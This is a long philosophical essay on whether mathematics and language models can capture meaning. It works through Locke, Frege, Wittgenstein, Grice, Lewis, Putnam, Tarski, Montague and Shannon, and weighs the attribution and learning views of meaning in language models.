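# Can mathematics capture meaning if meaning exists only in human heads?

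## The question and the words it turns on

Whether mathematics can capture meaning is an old question in the philosophy of language, and language models have made it a question in computer science too. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and current models write fluent prose on almost any subject. Philosophers and researchers disagree about how much of what people mean by their words such a program can capture. On the attribution view, marks, sounds and machine states have meaning only because people assign it to them, so readers supply whatever meaning a model's output has. On the learning view, the structure in what people say and write is enough for a model to acquire meaning, or a real part of it.

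Both views have firm defenders. The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) mean the title of their paper, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, literally. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the models have probably already acquired important aspects of meaning. The two sides disagree partly because they use some words differently and partly because an inference is missing a step.

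### Three claims and a missing step

A popular argument against language models is that meaning exists only in people's heads and a text is just marks, so a machine that has seen only texts cannot have got any meaning from them. This argument conflates three claims.

1. Meaning exists only in human heads.
2. Marks and machine states mean something only because people attribute meaning to them.
3. Mathematics therefore cannot describe meaning, and a trained model cannot learn it.

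Claim 1 is about where meaning is, and claim 2 is about how marks get it. One can hold either without the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend claim 2 for the outputs of language models while assuming that word meanings involve relations to things in the world and rest on a community's conventions, neither of which is inside anyone's head. Piantadosi and Hill come close to holding claim 1 without claim 2. They locate meaning in the head, in the relations among a system's internal states, but see no reason why the head must be human.

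Claim 3 does not follow from claim 1, and preferences show why. A liking for tea is in the drinker's head and nowhere in the teapot. Yet utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into its modern form in the 1940s, describes preferences with numbers. Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Offer her either a certain coffee or a gamble that gives tea with probability *p* and water otherwise. If she stops caring which she gets at *p* = 0.7, then on a scale where tea scores 1 and water scores 0,

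$$u(\text{coffee}) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

If Ana's choices are consistent in a few ways (for instance, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer A to C), a single function *u* ranks every gamble over these drinks by its expected score. An observer can estimate the function from her choices alone. Its scale is arbitrary, since *au* + *b* fits the same choices for any positive *a*. The function describes a state of Ana's head but is not itself such a state.

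This refutes only the inference. Preferences show up in choices, and someone may doubt that meanings show up in anything as easy to observe. To infer claim 3 from the claim that meaning exists only in heads, a defender has to add a premise, and the two halves of claim 3 need different ones. For "mathematics cannot describe meaning", the premise would be that meaning has no structure that relations between items could express. That is hard to believe of meaning in general, because "the cat is asleep" rules out "the cat is awake", and a logician can write that relation down. It is easier to believe of some felt quality that a word has for a person, if such a quality is part of the word's meaning.

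Two claims could support "a trained model cannot learn it". The first is that the observable traces of meaning fit too many different meanings for any learner to find the right one. Bender and Koller (2020) argue along these lines in *Climbing towards NLU*, where they write that text alone gives a learner too little signal. The second, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on, is that a system has meanings only if it has certain states of its own, such as intentions, which training on text cannot produce. Both are substantive claims about learning that need their own arguments, because neither follows from the observation that meaning is in heads or from claim 2. If people's attributions are the only source of meaning for a model's states, the model has no meaning of its own, but it could still hold an accurate description of what people mean, just as a page listing Ana's utilities describes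 her preferences without having any itself.

### Form, meaning and reference

Form is the observable side of language, which for Bender and Koller includes marks on a page, pixels, bytes and the movements of the speech organs. The letters g-i-f-t are the same form in English and German, but an English reader takes them to mean "present" and a German reader "poison".

Speaker meaning is what a speaker intends to convey by an utterance on a particular occasion. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may mean that the host should shut the window. Conventional meaning is what an expression means in a language, whoever uses it. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, "boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. The two kinds of meaning constrain each other. The speaker's intention determines which convention applies, but a speaker in Toronto who says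 there is something in the boot can't expect the word to refer to part of a car.

Bender and Koller put this in set notation. Let *E* be the expressions of a language, *I* the intents that people use them to communicate, and *S* the conventional meanings. Speaker meaning is a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, which pairs expressions with intents, and conventional meaning is a relation *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*. A speaker with intent *i* picks an expression *e* whose conventional meaning *s* suits the situation. The listener recovers *s* from *e*, then works out *i* from what she knows about the speaker and the circumstances. Bender and Koller deny that a model can learn either *M* or *C* from form. Piantadosi and Hill mostly use "meaning" for something else, the place of a concept in a network of other concepts, so much of the apparent contradiction between the two papers arises because they are about different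 things.

Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing in the world it stands for, as "Paris" stands for the city. Reference cannot be the whole of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill point out that "morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, though people once thought they were two different objects, and that anyone can understand "aphid-sized accordion" even though no such accordion exists.

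Grounding is a connection between symbols and the things they are about that does not run only through other symbols. A toddler who has bitten into a lemon has this connection for the word "lemon". A person who has only a dictionary in a language she cannot read does not, because each word she looks up is explained by other words she doesn't understand. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) use a stricter definition, in which an agent grounds a symbol by experiencing the situations where its use is relevant, and the agent's own goals determine what is relevant. A model without goals or experience does not meet this definition, whatever it has learned. Under the looser definition, it is still an open question whether a model can get an indirect connection to lemons from sentences written by people who have bitten into them.

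### Original and derived intentionality

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Despite its name, it belongs to beliefs, hopes and fears as well as intentions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains. Intentionality is original if it does not depend on an interpreter and derived if it does. A shopper's wish for milk is about milk whether or not anyone interprets it. The word "milk" on her shopping list is about milk because she and other people use it that way. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models, calling the original kind "intrinsic", and traces the derived kind to users and their practices of interpretation.

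Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate this dependence on users with an American drinks machine that enters a physical state, Q, when it accepts a quarter. Its owners ship it to Panama, where it also accepts quarter-balboas, because US mints struck them from the same stock and the machine cannot tell the two coins apart. In the United States, Q meant "quarter here" and a quarter-balboa that triggered it was a slug, but in Panama the quarter is the slug. What counts as a mistake has changed because the people around the machine have different purposes, although nothing inside it has changed.

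Believers in original intentionality conclude that Q never really meant anything. Dennett and Haugeland describe the case sympathetically but regard the contrast with human minds as a persuasive theme, "not really an argument". They think the most promising approach is to deny that human thoughts have any special original aboutness either. So claim 2 depends on a distinction that some philosophers reject.

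Another sense of "means" requires no interpreter. Smoke means fire in this sense, and did before there were people. This kind of meaning does not allow for error, though, and most philosophers want an account of meaning that does, because beliefs and sentences can be wrong.

### Meaning and understanding

Meaning belongs to expressions or states, while understanding is an ability or condition of a subject. A stop sign, for example, means *stop* but doesn't understand anything. People can also pass on a meaning they don't understand. In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and doesn't know whether the speaker meant the animal or the sports equipment. She still reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." What the first speaker meant gives her report a definite content, even though she doesn't know what that content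 is.

Whether a model's sentences mean something is a separate question from whether the model understands them. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, is mainly about understanding. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes a word's meaning, which definitions can describe, from its being meaningful *to* someone. It concludes that language models can "understand" language abstractly, but that the words they process probably aren't meaningful to them.

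### Interpreter, learner, analyst

"Observer" has three meanings in this debate. An interpreter assigns meaning to marks or states. A learner, human or machine, forms a model from data. An analyst examines a system from outside and says what its states represent.

All three have dealt with Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Greece and Crete. A palace scribe at Knossos who read a tablet as a count of sheep was an interpreter. More than three thousand years later, Alice Kober and Michael Ventris were learners. Kober noticed groups of words that began with the same signs and ended with different ones, as words do in an inflected language. Ventris arranged the signs in a grid according to the consonants and vowels they seemed to share, tried out the names of Cretan towns, and in 1952 found that the language was Greek. A historian who uses his work notes to determine which sounds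 the grid had right at each date is an analyst. She describes what Ventris's grid represented, and she can do this without considering what the tablets record.

Nobody could read Linear B at sight, but its marks carried enough for Michael Ventris to work out what they meant, with help from his knowledge of Greek, the geography of Crete and the kinds of records palaces keep. This is a fair reply to the argument, sometimes made by people who say that texts contain no meaning, that otherwise anyone could read a foreign language at sight. Much of the dispute between the two views is about how much a learner can do without such background knowledge.

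With a language model, the interpreter is the user who reads the output, the learner is the model in training, and the analyst is a researcher who studies the model's internal states. These roles are easy to confuse, for instance by moving from "the user supplies the meaning when she reads" to "the model learned nothing about meaning". The analyst's position is disputed. Piantadosi and Hill hold that we can determine what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or design. Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, objects to computational descriptions in general because they depend on choices that the physical facts do not settle: what counts as a state, where the system ends, and how to map its states onto something else. If he is right, the analyst is partly an interpreter, and some of what she reports finding comes from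 her own choices.

### What a language model does

Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to lower the penalty. This process repeats over an enormous body of text, and no one specifies what any word stands for.

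An embedding is the list of numbers the model uses internally to represent a word or text. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar lists.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that "bat" receives the same list of numbers whether it refers to the animal or the club. This is true only where the word enters the model. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the two uses end up with different lists. Whether that is a difference in meaning is a separate question.

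The term "language model" has also broadened. Bender and Koller use it only for systems trained solely to predict strings, whereas *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also uses "LLM" for models that process images and tool commands. An argument about text alone doesn't necessarily apply to those models.

### The two views at their strongest

The attribution view starts from the fact that an expression is a physical object to which infinitely many possible languages would give different meanings, so something has to select one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people's intentions do this, within the limits of convention. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in the window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they think she has said something true. But what she said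 was false, because she meant the animal. Such an intention needn't be conscious or sophisticated; it is enough that a thought about the animal led her to speak.

On this view, a model's training gives it at most expectations about tokens. A community could have texts that match English ones sign for sign, while its words mean wildly different things. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same internal numbers and produce the same output as one trained on English, so nothing in it depends on what the words mean. Readers supply the meaning, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning, and they grant that people can gain real knowledge from it.

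The learning view starts from the fact that people wrote the text and their concepts shaped it. Piantadosi and Hill compare the model's task to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. They also cite a result from the study of dynamical systems, that a one-dimensional record of a system with many dimensions is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole. Text may be this kind of partial record of thought.

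On this view, the meaning to be recovered is a concept's conceptual role, which is its place in a network of inferences and associations. For Piantadosi and Hill, knowing what a postage stamp is roughly means knowing that one pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. A stamp needs no particular look or material and could be made of glass. A system whose internal states stand in the right relations has that much of the meaning, by the same standard that applies to people. It may lack the rest, just as people meant something by "water" before they knew its chemical composition and meant more by it afterwards.

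Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. Others on this side make stronger claims about reference. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Anders Søgaard, who argues that reference is probably learnable from raw text because patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and across senses such as sight. It also cites Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argue that a language model can meet the conditions for grounded reference without a body.

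## Is meaning in the head? From Locke to Putnam

In *Of Words*, the third book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke gives a classic defence of the premise that meaning exists only in heads. He begins with the fact that a person's thoughts are invisible to everyone else. To share them, people need signs that others can perceive, and sounds are convenient because they are quick to make and come in great variety. Locke concludes that a word directly stands only for an idea in the mind of the person who uses it.

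Locke argues that nobody can make a word the sign of something he has no idea of. A child who has noticed only the colour of gold uses "gold" for that colour, and so also uses it for the same colour in a peacock's tail. Someone who has also noticed the metal's weight uses the word for a shining, yellow, heavy substance, and better-informed speakers add that it melts and can be hammered into shape. They all say "gold", but each can mean by it only what his own idea contains.

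This explains why there are many languages, since no sound is naturally connected to an idea, and why a parrot that makes the right sounds has no language. It also explains how two people can misunderstand each other without noticing.

Locke knew that speakers also suppose their words mark the ideas in other people's minds and stand for things as they really are. He accepted that common use determines what counts as speaking properly, and reported that even the emperor Augustus admitted he could not make a new Latin word. But nothing in Locke's theory guarantees that two people who talk about gold have matching ideas. Elsewhere in the *Essay* he considers whether a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and says nobody could ever find out.

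### Frege and Wittgenstein on private ideas

Gottlob Frege, the German logician, objected that if meanings were ideas, people could not disagree. "The Thought" (1918) argues that each idea belongs to exactly one person. If the Pythagorean theorem were an idea, Ana would have one theorem in her mind and Ben would have another. Ana could then call hers true and Ben could call his false without contradicting each other, just as Ana can have a headache when Ben has none. But mathematicians do contradict each other, and they work on the same theorems. So what a sentence expresses, which Frege called a thought, is not an idea.

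Frege's earlier paper "On Sense and Reference" (1892) illustrates this with someone looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is like the reference of an expression, and the image on the viewer's retina is like an idea, because nobody else has it. The image that the lens forms inside the telescope lies between the two and is like the expression's sense, the way the expression presents its reference. This image shows the moon from only one side and depends on where the telescope stands, but several people can look at it.

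Frege placed thoughts in a "third realm", separate from physical things and from ideas. *The Extremely Special Third Realm* explains that, in his view, the senses cannot perceive thoughts, just as they cannot perceive ideas, but thoughts exist whether or not anyone has them in mind, as trees and stones do. The weak point is his account of how people gain access to this realm. Frege mentions a "non-sensible something" without which everyone would stay shut up in an inner world, and Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, argues that language enables people to grasp thoughts. Still, Frege is plainly right that two people can consider the same claim, and the objection to Locke needs only this, not a third realm.

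Locke could reply that different people's ideas are close copies of each other. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), gives a reason to think that the copies would make no difference. He imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might contain different things, things that keep changing, or nothing at all. If people still have a use for the word "beetle", that use cannot depend on what is in any particular box.

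Wittgenstein argued against the idea that words like "pain" get their meaning by naming a private inner object. This matters here because a felt quality was the best candidate for a part of meaning that no mathematical relation could express. If he is right, such a quality adds nothing to what a word means in a shared language. He has not shown that the quality doesn't exist, and one could fairly object that "pain" would no longer serve its purpose in a community where nothing hurt.

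### Grice on what a speaker intends

A speaker can mean something by a gesture or a drawing that has no agreed meaning. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, tried to explain what this involves. He first set aside natural meaning, the kind smoke has when it means fire, which leaves no room for error. But three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called this second kind non-natural meaning.

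Lecture notes from the University of Washington set out his analysis in clauses, following a version by P. F. Strawson. A speaker means that *p* by uttering *x* if and only if, in uttering *x*, she intends

1. to produce in a hearer the belief that *p*;
2. that the hearer recognise this intention; and
3. that the hearer base his belief that *p* on recognising it.

"Uttering" covers anything a person does to communicate something. Grice arrived at the clauses through counterexamples. A man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, and his plan depends on the detective not noticing his intention. So the speaker must want the hearer to recognise her intention. That is still not enough. Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, wanting her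 to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants her to believe it. He has let her know that John is dead without telling her so, because the head is sufficient proof whatever he intends.

The third clause rules out the Herod case, and Grice supports it with two others. If he shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, the photograph has the same effect as it would if Mr X had found it by accident. If he draws the scene instead, the drawing has its effect only if Mr X thinks Grice is trying to inform him of something and not just doodling. Grice therefore means something by the drawing but not by the photograph. For orders and requests, he replaces the belief with another response within the hearer's control.

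Grice then suggested that what an expression means in general is, very roughly, what people intend to achieve by it. The British Academy's *Paul Grice* calls the project a "heroic two-stage attempt" to explain linguistic meaning by psychology. In 1965 John Searle, who later devised the Chinese room, raised a difficulty for it. Italian troops capture an American soldier, who wants them to think he is German. The only German he knows is a line from a Goethe poem about the land where lemon trees bloom, and he recites it hoping they will recognise what he wants them to believe. His intentions seem to fit Grice's clauses, yet Searle denies that he means "I am a German soldier", because what a speaker can mean by a sentence depends partly on what the sentence already means.

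Even if Grice's analysis is right, it gives little support to the idea that meanings are hidden from observers. He says people judge intentions by normal usage and by context. When a man shouts for a "pump" at a fire, for example, they can tell he doesn't want a bicycle pump. And sometimes there seems to be no finished intention in the head to discover. Grice remarks that when a philosopher has to explain an obscure passage in his own work, his answer is more like a decision than a memory.

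### Lewis on languages and the people who use them

The collection *Language, mind, and knowledge* (edited by Gunderson, 1975) includes both the best-known attack on the premise that meanings are in the head, by Hilary Putnam, and David Lewis's "Languages and Language". Lewis shows how meaning can depend on people and still be described by mathematics.

A language, for Lewis, is a function that pairs sentences with meanings. In the simplest case the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which it is true. If Σ is the set of sentences and *W* the set of worlds, a language is a function

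$$L : \Sigma \to \mathcal{P}(W),$$

and a sentence *s* is true in *L* at a world *w* exactly when *w* ∈ *L*(*s*). One such function pairs "it is raining" with the worlds where it is raining. Another pairs the same words with the worlds where it is dry. Both functions exist, in the sense in which any function exists, and neither depends on anyone speaking it.

What people do determines which function is their language. Lewis proposed that a population uses *L* if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in *L*. Speakers are truthful in *L* if they utter *s* only when they believe that the actual world is in *L*(*s*), and hearers are trusting if they come to believe this when somebody else utters *s*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shared habit is a convention only if everyone expects the others to conform and this expectation gives each person a reason to conform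 too. People must also prefer general conformity, and it must be true that another language could have served as well. All of this must be common knowledge.

In an earlier paper, *General Semantics*, Lewis had already separated the description of possible languages from the psychological and social facts about which one people use, and warned that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics". The popular argument that mathematics cannot capture meaning because people create meaning mixes them. On Lewis's account, people do determine what their words mean, in that they determine which of many mathematical objects describes their language.

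That leaves the problem of finding the right function. Suppose that people say "it is raining" only on dry days. They may be liars who speak English, or honest speakers of a language in which the sentence means that it is dry. Watching whether listeners take umbrellas would help, but an observer has to work out beliefs and meanings together. John Hawthorne raised another difficulty in 1990. Countless functions agree on every sentence short enough for anyone to say but differ on longer ones, so the convention fits all of them. Lewis replied in 1992 that the meanings of the longer sentences follow from extending the grammar of the used ones in a straightforward way. So even in Lewis's theory, usage determines a language only together with a preference for simple rules.

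### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

Putnam's target was a pair of assumptions. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, interprets "psychological state" narrowly, as a state that requires nothing to exist outside the person who is in it. Knowing that it is raining is not narrow in this sense, since it requires rain. If *n* is a speaker's narrow state, the assumptions amount to

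$$\text{meaning} = f(n), \qquad \text{extension} = g(\text{meaning}) = g(f(n)).$$

Two speakers in the same narrow state must then use the word for the same things. Putnam designed his thought experiment to show that they could use it for different things.

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, describes a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes and seas looks and behaves like water, and people there call it "water", but its chemical formula is different and complicated, and Putnam shortens it to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets, and would correct themselves once they analysed the liquid. In 1750, no one on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts and feelings about what they called "water". Yet Oscar's word applied to H₂O and his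 double's to XYZ, so the same narrow psychological state goes with different extensions.

deRosset (2022) calls the claim that psychological state does not determine extension "Weaker Putnam". To conclude that meanings are not in the head, one also needs the assumption that meaning determines extension. Putnam kept that assumption and gave up the other, and summed up the result by writing that meanings "just ain't in the head".

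The example is flawed because human bodies are largely water, so Oscar and his double can't be exact physical copies. Another of Putnam's cases avoids this problem. Sacramento State's *Putnam* describes a Twin Earth where "aluminum" applies to molybdenum, and the ordinary speaker there is in the same psychological state as his counterpart on Earth.

Putnam also gave an example set on Earth. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of each was the same. Still, when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other people can tell the trees apart and he used the word as a member of their community. He called this the division of linguistic labour. He suggested that every community has some words whose tests only some speakers know, and that everyone else relies on those speakers. Locke's child, who calls the peacock's tail gold, applies the word correctly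 to his own idea, but for Putnam he is wrong, because what "gold" applies to does not depend on what the child has noticed.

These cases also raise a problem for Lewis. To be truthful in English, a speaker must say "that is an elm" only if he believes it is an elm. If what he believes depends on him alone, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches seems to have no belief about elms in particular. If his belief is about elms because of how other people use the word, then Lewis explains the language by beliefs that already depend on it. Jackman argues that Lewis can keep each speaker's beliefs independent of other people's usage only by denying that the speakers share a language.

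### Replies in defence of the head

In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, a majority of philosophers favoured externalism about mental content, but roughly a quarter favoured internalism. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer was therefore exaggerating when she told the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now", meaning that philosophers accept Putnam's conclusion.

One possible reply is that XYZ is water too. There could be two kinds of water, just as there are two minerals that people call jade. The whole argument depends on the intuition that there are not, as notes on Putnam from the University of Washington emphasise. Barbara Malt found in 1994 that ordinary use of "water" follows chemistry only loosely. For example, people estimated that tea contains more H₂O than some of the liquids they call water. But this reply doesn't answer the elm and beech case, because that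 case doesn't depend on chemistry.

Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), accepts the intuition but denies that it shows that meaning is outside the head. Oscar has in mind roughly "whatever has the same structure as the stuff causing *this* experience". His double has the same type of thought, but about his own experience, so it picks out a different liquid. Similarly, two people who each think "I am hungry" have the same type of thought about different people. Searle also notes that Putnam at least knows that elms are not beeches, so his concepts of the two trees are not quite the same. A speaker can also intend "elm" to apply to whatever the experts apply it to, and this intention is in the speaker's head.

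Putnam and Searle disagree less than they seem to. Even on Searle's account, finding out what Oscar's word applies to requires examining the lakes, and finding out which trees are elms requires asking a botanist. Searle counts the rule for finding the extension as the meaning, while Putnam counts the extension itself as part of the meaning.

Jerry Fodor, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), treated this rule as a kind of content in its own right. Narrow content is content that depends only on what is inside the thinker. Fodor represented it as a function *N* from surroundings to ordinary content. For the two Oscars,

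$$N(\text{Earth}) = \mathrm{H_2O}, \qquad N(\text{Twin Earth}) = \mathrm{XYZ}.$$

They share *N*, but its value differs between them. The conceptual roles that Piantadosi and Hill find in language models closely resemble narrow content, since they too consist of relations among internal states. Robert Stalnaker objected that functions like *N* are too easy to find. A woman's height, for instance, gives a function from crowds to whether she is the tallest person in them, but nobody would call her height a kind of content. *N* therefore needs something more to count as meaning. Fodor himself had concluded by 1994 that psychology could do without narrow content.

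Noam Chomsky's reply is more radical, because he doubts that words refer to things in the world. He thinks people do the referring, using words in ways that depend on their interests. A cup of water becomes tea when someone puts a tea bag in it. If the waterworks filtered the supply through tea leaves, the tap might deliver exactly the same liquid, but people would call it water. If London burned down, its citizens could rebuild it somewhere else and it would still be London, so it is hard to say what physical object the name stands for.

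Chomsky thinks linguistics should study I-language, a system inside an individual speaker. Lewis's function leaves this system out. The expressions |*x* − 1| and √(*x*² − 2*x* + 1) give the same output for every real number but describe different procedures, and Chomsky wants to know which procedure a speaker's mind uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theoretical linguists also prefer to study the language of an individual, and think languages such as English or Hungarian are poorly suited to scientific study. This is a strong defence of studying language in the head, but it doesn't support the view that mathematics cannot describe what is there, since Chomsky's own theories are formal descriptions of that system.

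Most of these writers agree that words have their meanings because of people. Even in Putnam's argument, the lakes matter only because people use "water" for the kind of liquid in them. Frege comes closest to disagreeing, because he held that thoughts exist whether or not anyone thinks them, but people still determine which thought a German sentence expresses. The writers disagree about whether a word's meaning is inside any one person's head. Locke and Searle think it is, and Chomsky places there the part of meaning he thinks a science can study. For Putnam, a complete record of what one ignorant speaker said and thought about elms would not show which trees his word applies to, but a record that included the botanists might.

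## What mathematics captured first: truth, information and word statistics

Lewis's function pairs every sentence of a language with the set of worlds in which it is true. Nobody could write that function down as a list, because a language has infinitely many sentences. People understand sentences they have never heard, so there must be rules that lead from the meanings of words to the conditions under which a sentence is true. Logicians worked out such rules for artificial languages before anyone applied them to English.

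### Truth conditions

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski published definitions of truth for several formal languages in 1933, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, explains the idea informally. An adequate definition has to imply, for every sentence of the language, an equivalence of the form

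$$X \text{ is true if and only if } p,$$

where *p* is the sentence and *X* is a name for it. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This looks trivial because the same English words appear twice, first in quotation marks as the name of a sentence and then as a claim about snow. It looks less trivial when the sentence is foreign: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Tarski allows for such cases by letting *p* be a translation, but then whoever writes the equivalence has to know what the German sentence means. So Tarski takes meaning for granted and uses it to define truth. Many later philosophers and linguists went in the opposite direction and used truth to explain meaning.

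Tarski thought his method could apply to English only approximately. One reason is the liar paradox, in which the equivalence for a sentence like "This sentence is not true" is a contradiction. Tarski concluded that a language with ordinary logic cannot contain both names for its own sentences and its own word "true". He therefore defined truth for one language, the object language, in a richer one, the metalanguage. English has no such division, and nobody knows exactly which expressions count as English sentences. He thought the best one could do was replace part of English with a precise language that differs from it as little as possible.

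Tarski's definition works up from the parts of a sentence. The parts of "every dog barks" are conditions, such as "*x* is a dog" and "*x* barks", which are neither true nor false until something takes the place of *x*. Tarski therefore starts with a relation he calls satisfaction. Rex satisfies "*x* is a dog" if Rex is a dog. Tarski first states which objects satisfy the simplest conditions, then gives a rule for each way of combining them. For instance, an object satisfies "*x* is a dog or *x* barks" if it satisfies at least one of the two halves. Once no free *x* is left, the result is a sentence that either every object satisfies or none does. Tarski calls the sentence true if every object satisfies it.

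The American logician Richard Montague at first shared the doubts about English. In 1964 he and Donald Kalish wrote that a systematic study of its logic would be extremely laborious or impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011), he seems to have changed his mind after preparing a seminar in Amsterdam in 1966, for which he read W. V. Quine and Noam Chomsky. Montague (1970) opens *Universal grammar* by declaring that there is "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. He supported this with a general theory and a full analysis of a small fragment of English.

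The theory relies on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a compound expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Let *f* be a function that assigns meanings to the basic expressions. For each grammatical operation *F* that joins two expressions, there is a matching operation *G* that joins their meanings. A meaning assignment *g* for the whole language must agree with *f* on the basic expressions and satisfy

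$$g(F(a, b)) = G(g(a), g(b)).$$

If each expression has only one grammatical analysis, exactly one function *g* does this. Choosing *f* and the operations therefore fixes the meaning of every sentence, including sentences nobody will ever say.

In a simplified version of Montague's method, nouns and intransitive verbs, such as "dog" and "barks" in "Every dog barks", stand for sets of individuals, and "every" stands for an operation on sets.

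1. "Dog" stands for a set *D*, and "barks" for a set *B*.
2. "Every" turns any set *X* into the collection of all sets that contain the whole of *X*.
3. So "every dog" stands for the collection of all sets that contain *D*. Informally, these are the properties that every dog has.
4. "Every dog barks" is true if and only if *B* is one of those sets, which means that

$$D \subseteq B.$$

Suppose the individuals are the dogs Rex and Fido, the cat Tom and the sea lion Sal. Then *D* = {Rex, Fido}. If Rex, Fido and Sal bark, *B* = {Rex, Fido, Sal}, which contains *D*, so the sentence is true. If Fido is silent, the sentence is false.

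The calculation is exact, but someone who already knew what "dog" means wrote its first step. If that person had written *D* = {Tom}, steps 2 to 4 would still work, and "every dog barks" would be true if and only if Tom barks. This would break no rule of grammar or logic. Montague's *f* is an input to the theory, and he defines truth only "under a given interpretation". The meaning of "every" is also an input, but a logician has to supply it only once for it to work with every noun.

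Many inferences are valid whatever their nouns mean. A model is a choice of individuals and of meanings for the words, and one sentence entails another if the second is true in every model where the first is true. "Every dog barks" and "Rex is a dog" together entail "Rex barks", because if the set of dogs *D* is part of the set of barkers *B*, and Rex is in *D*, then Rex is in *B*, whatever *D* and *B* contain. The inference from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is an animal" depends on what the nouns mean, so it fails in some models. To make it valid, someone has to add a rule that every dog is an animal. Logicians call such rules meaning postulates.

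Montague's approach also explained facts about English that grammarians had failed to explain. People say "The 6:05 hasn't arrived yet" but not "The 6:05 has arrived yet". Similarly, they say "no man ever walks" but not "every man ever walks". In 1980 William Ladusaw proposed that words like "yet" and "ever" need an expression that permits inferences from a larger set to a smaller one. "No man walks" entails "no father walks", so "no" meets this condition. Linguists have had to refine the proposal, but they could not have stated it without a mathematical account of what "no" contributes.

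Sets of actual individuals can't capture the meaning of some sentences. John can seek a unicorn even though there are none, but he can't find one. Montague therefore treated seeking as a relation to something more abstract than an individual. In general, he took a meaning to be a function of a possible world and a context of use. The context accounts for words like "I". For example, "I am hungry", said by Jones to Smith, entails "thou art hungry", said by Smith to Jones on the same occasion.

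Even so, the functions cannot distinguish some meanings that people distinguish. "Green grass is green" and "white snow is white" are true in every world, so both get the same function. Including the meanings of the parts in the meaning of the whole separates these two sentences, but it doesn't separate sentences that differ only in using "woodchuck" or "groundhog", which name the same species. On this account, anyone who believes that Phil is a groundhog also believes that he is a woodchuck, even if she doesn't know that both words name the same animal.

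Early artificial intelligence also needed people to supply interpretations. Shakey, a robot that the research institute SRI built around 1970, perceived its surroundings through sensors, interpreted sentences using its model of the world, and planned its actions. But Nunes and Antunes point out that programmers had carefully specified what its symbols stood for.

### Information

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon worked out how much a telephone or telegraph line could carry, ignoring what the messages mean. He granted that messages often refer to things, but called these semantic aspects "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The engineer has to reproduce at one end a message that someone selected at the other, and the equipment has to work for every message the sender might select.

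The amount of information therefore depends on the number of possible messages and how probable each one is. Shannon measured information in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so one symbol from a teletype with 32 equally likely symbols carries 5 bits. When the options are not equally likely, a message with probability *P* carries −log₂ *P* bits. In English text the letter E has a probability of about 0.12 and W about 0.02, so an E carries roughly 3 bits and a W nearly 6.

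Shannon's measure of information doesn't depend on meaning. If every string of five letters is equally likely, "bread" and "xqzvj" both carry about 23.5 bits. Warren Weaver made the same point in his introduction to Shannon's theory, writing that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry equal information. He added that although the engineering can ignore meaning, it might still turn out to matter for semantics.

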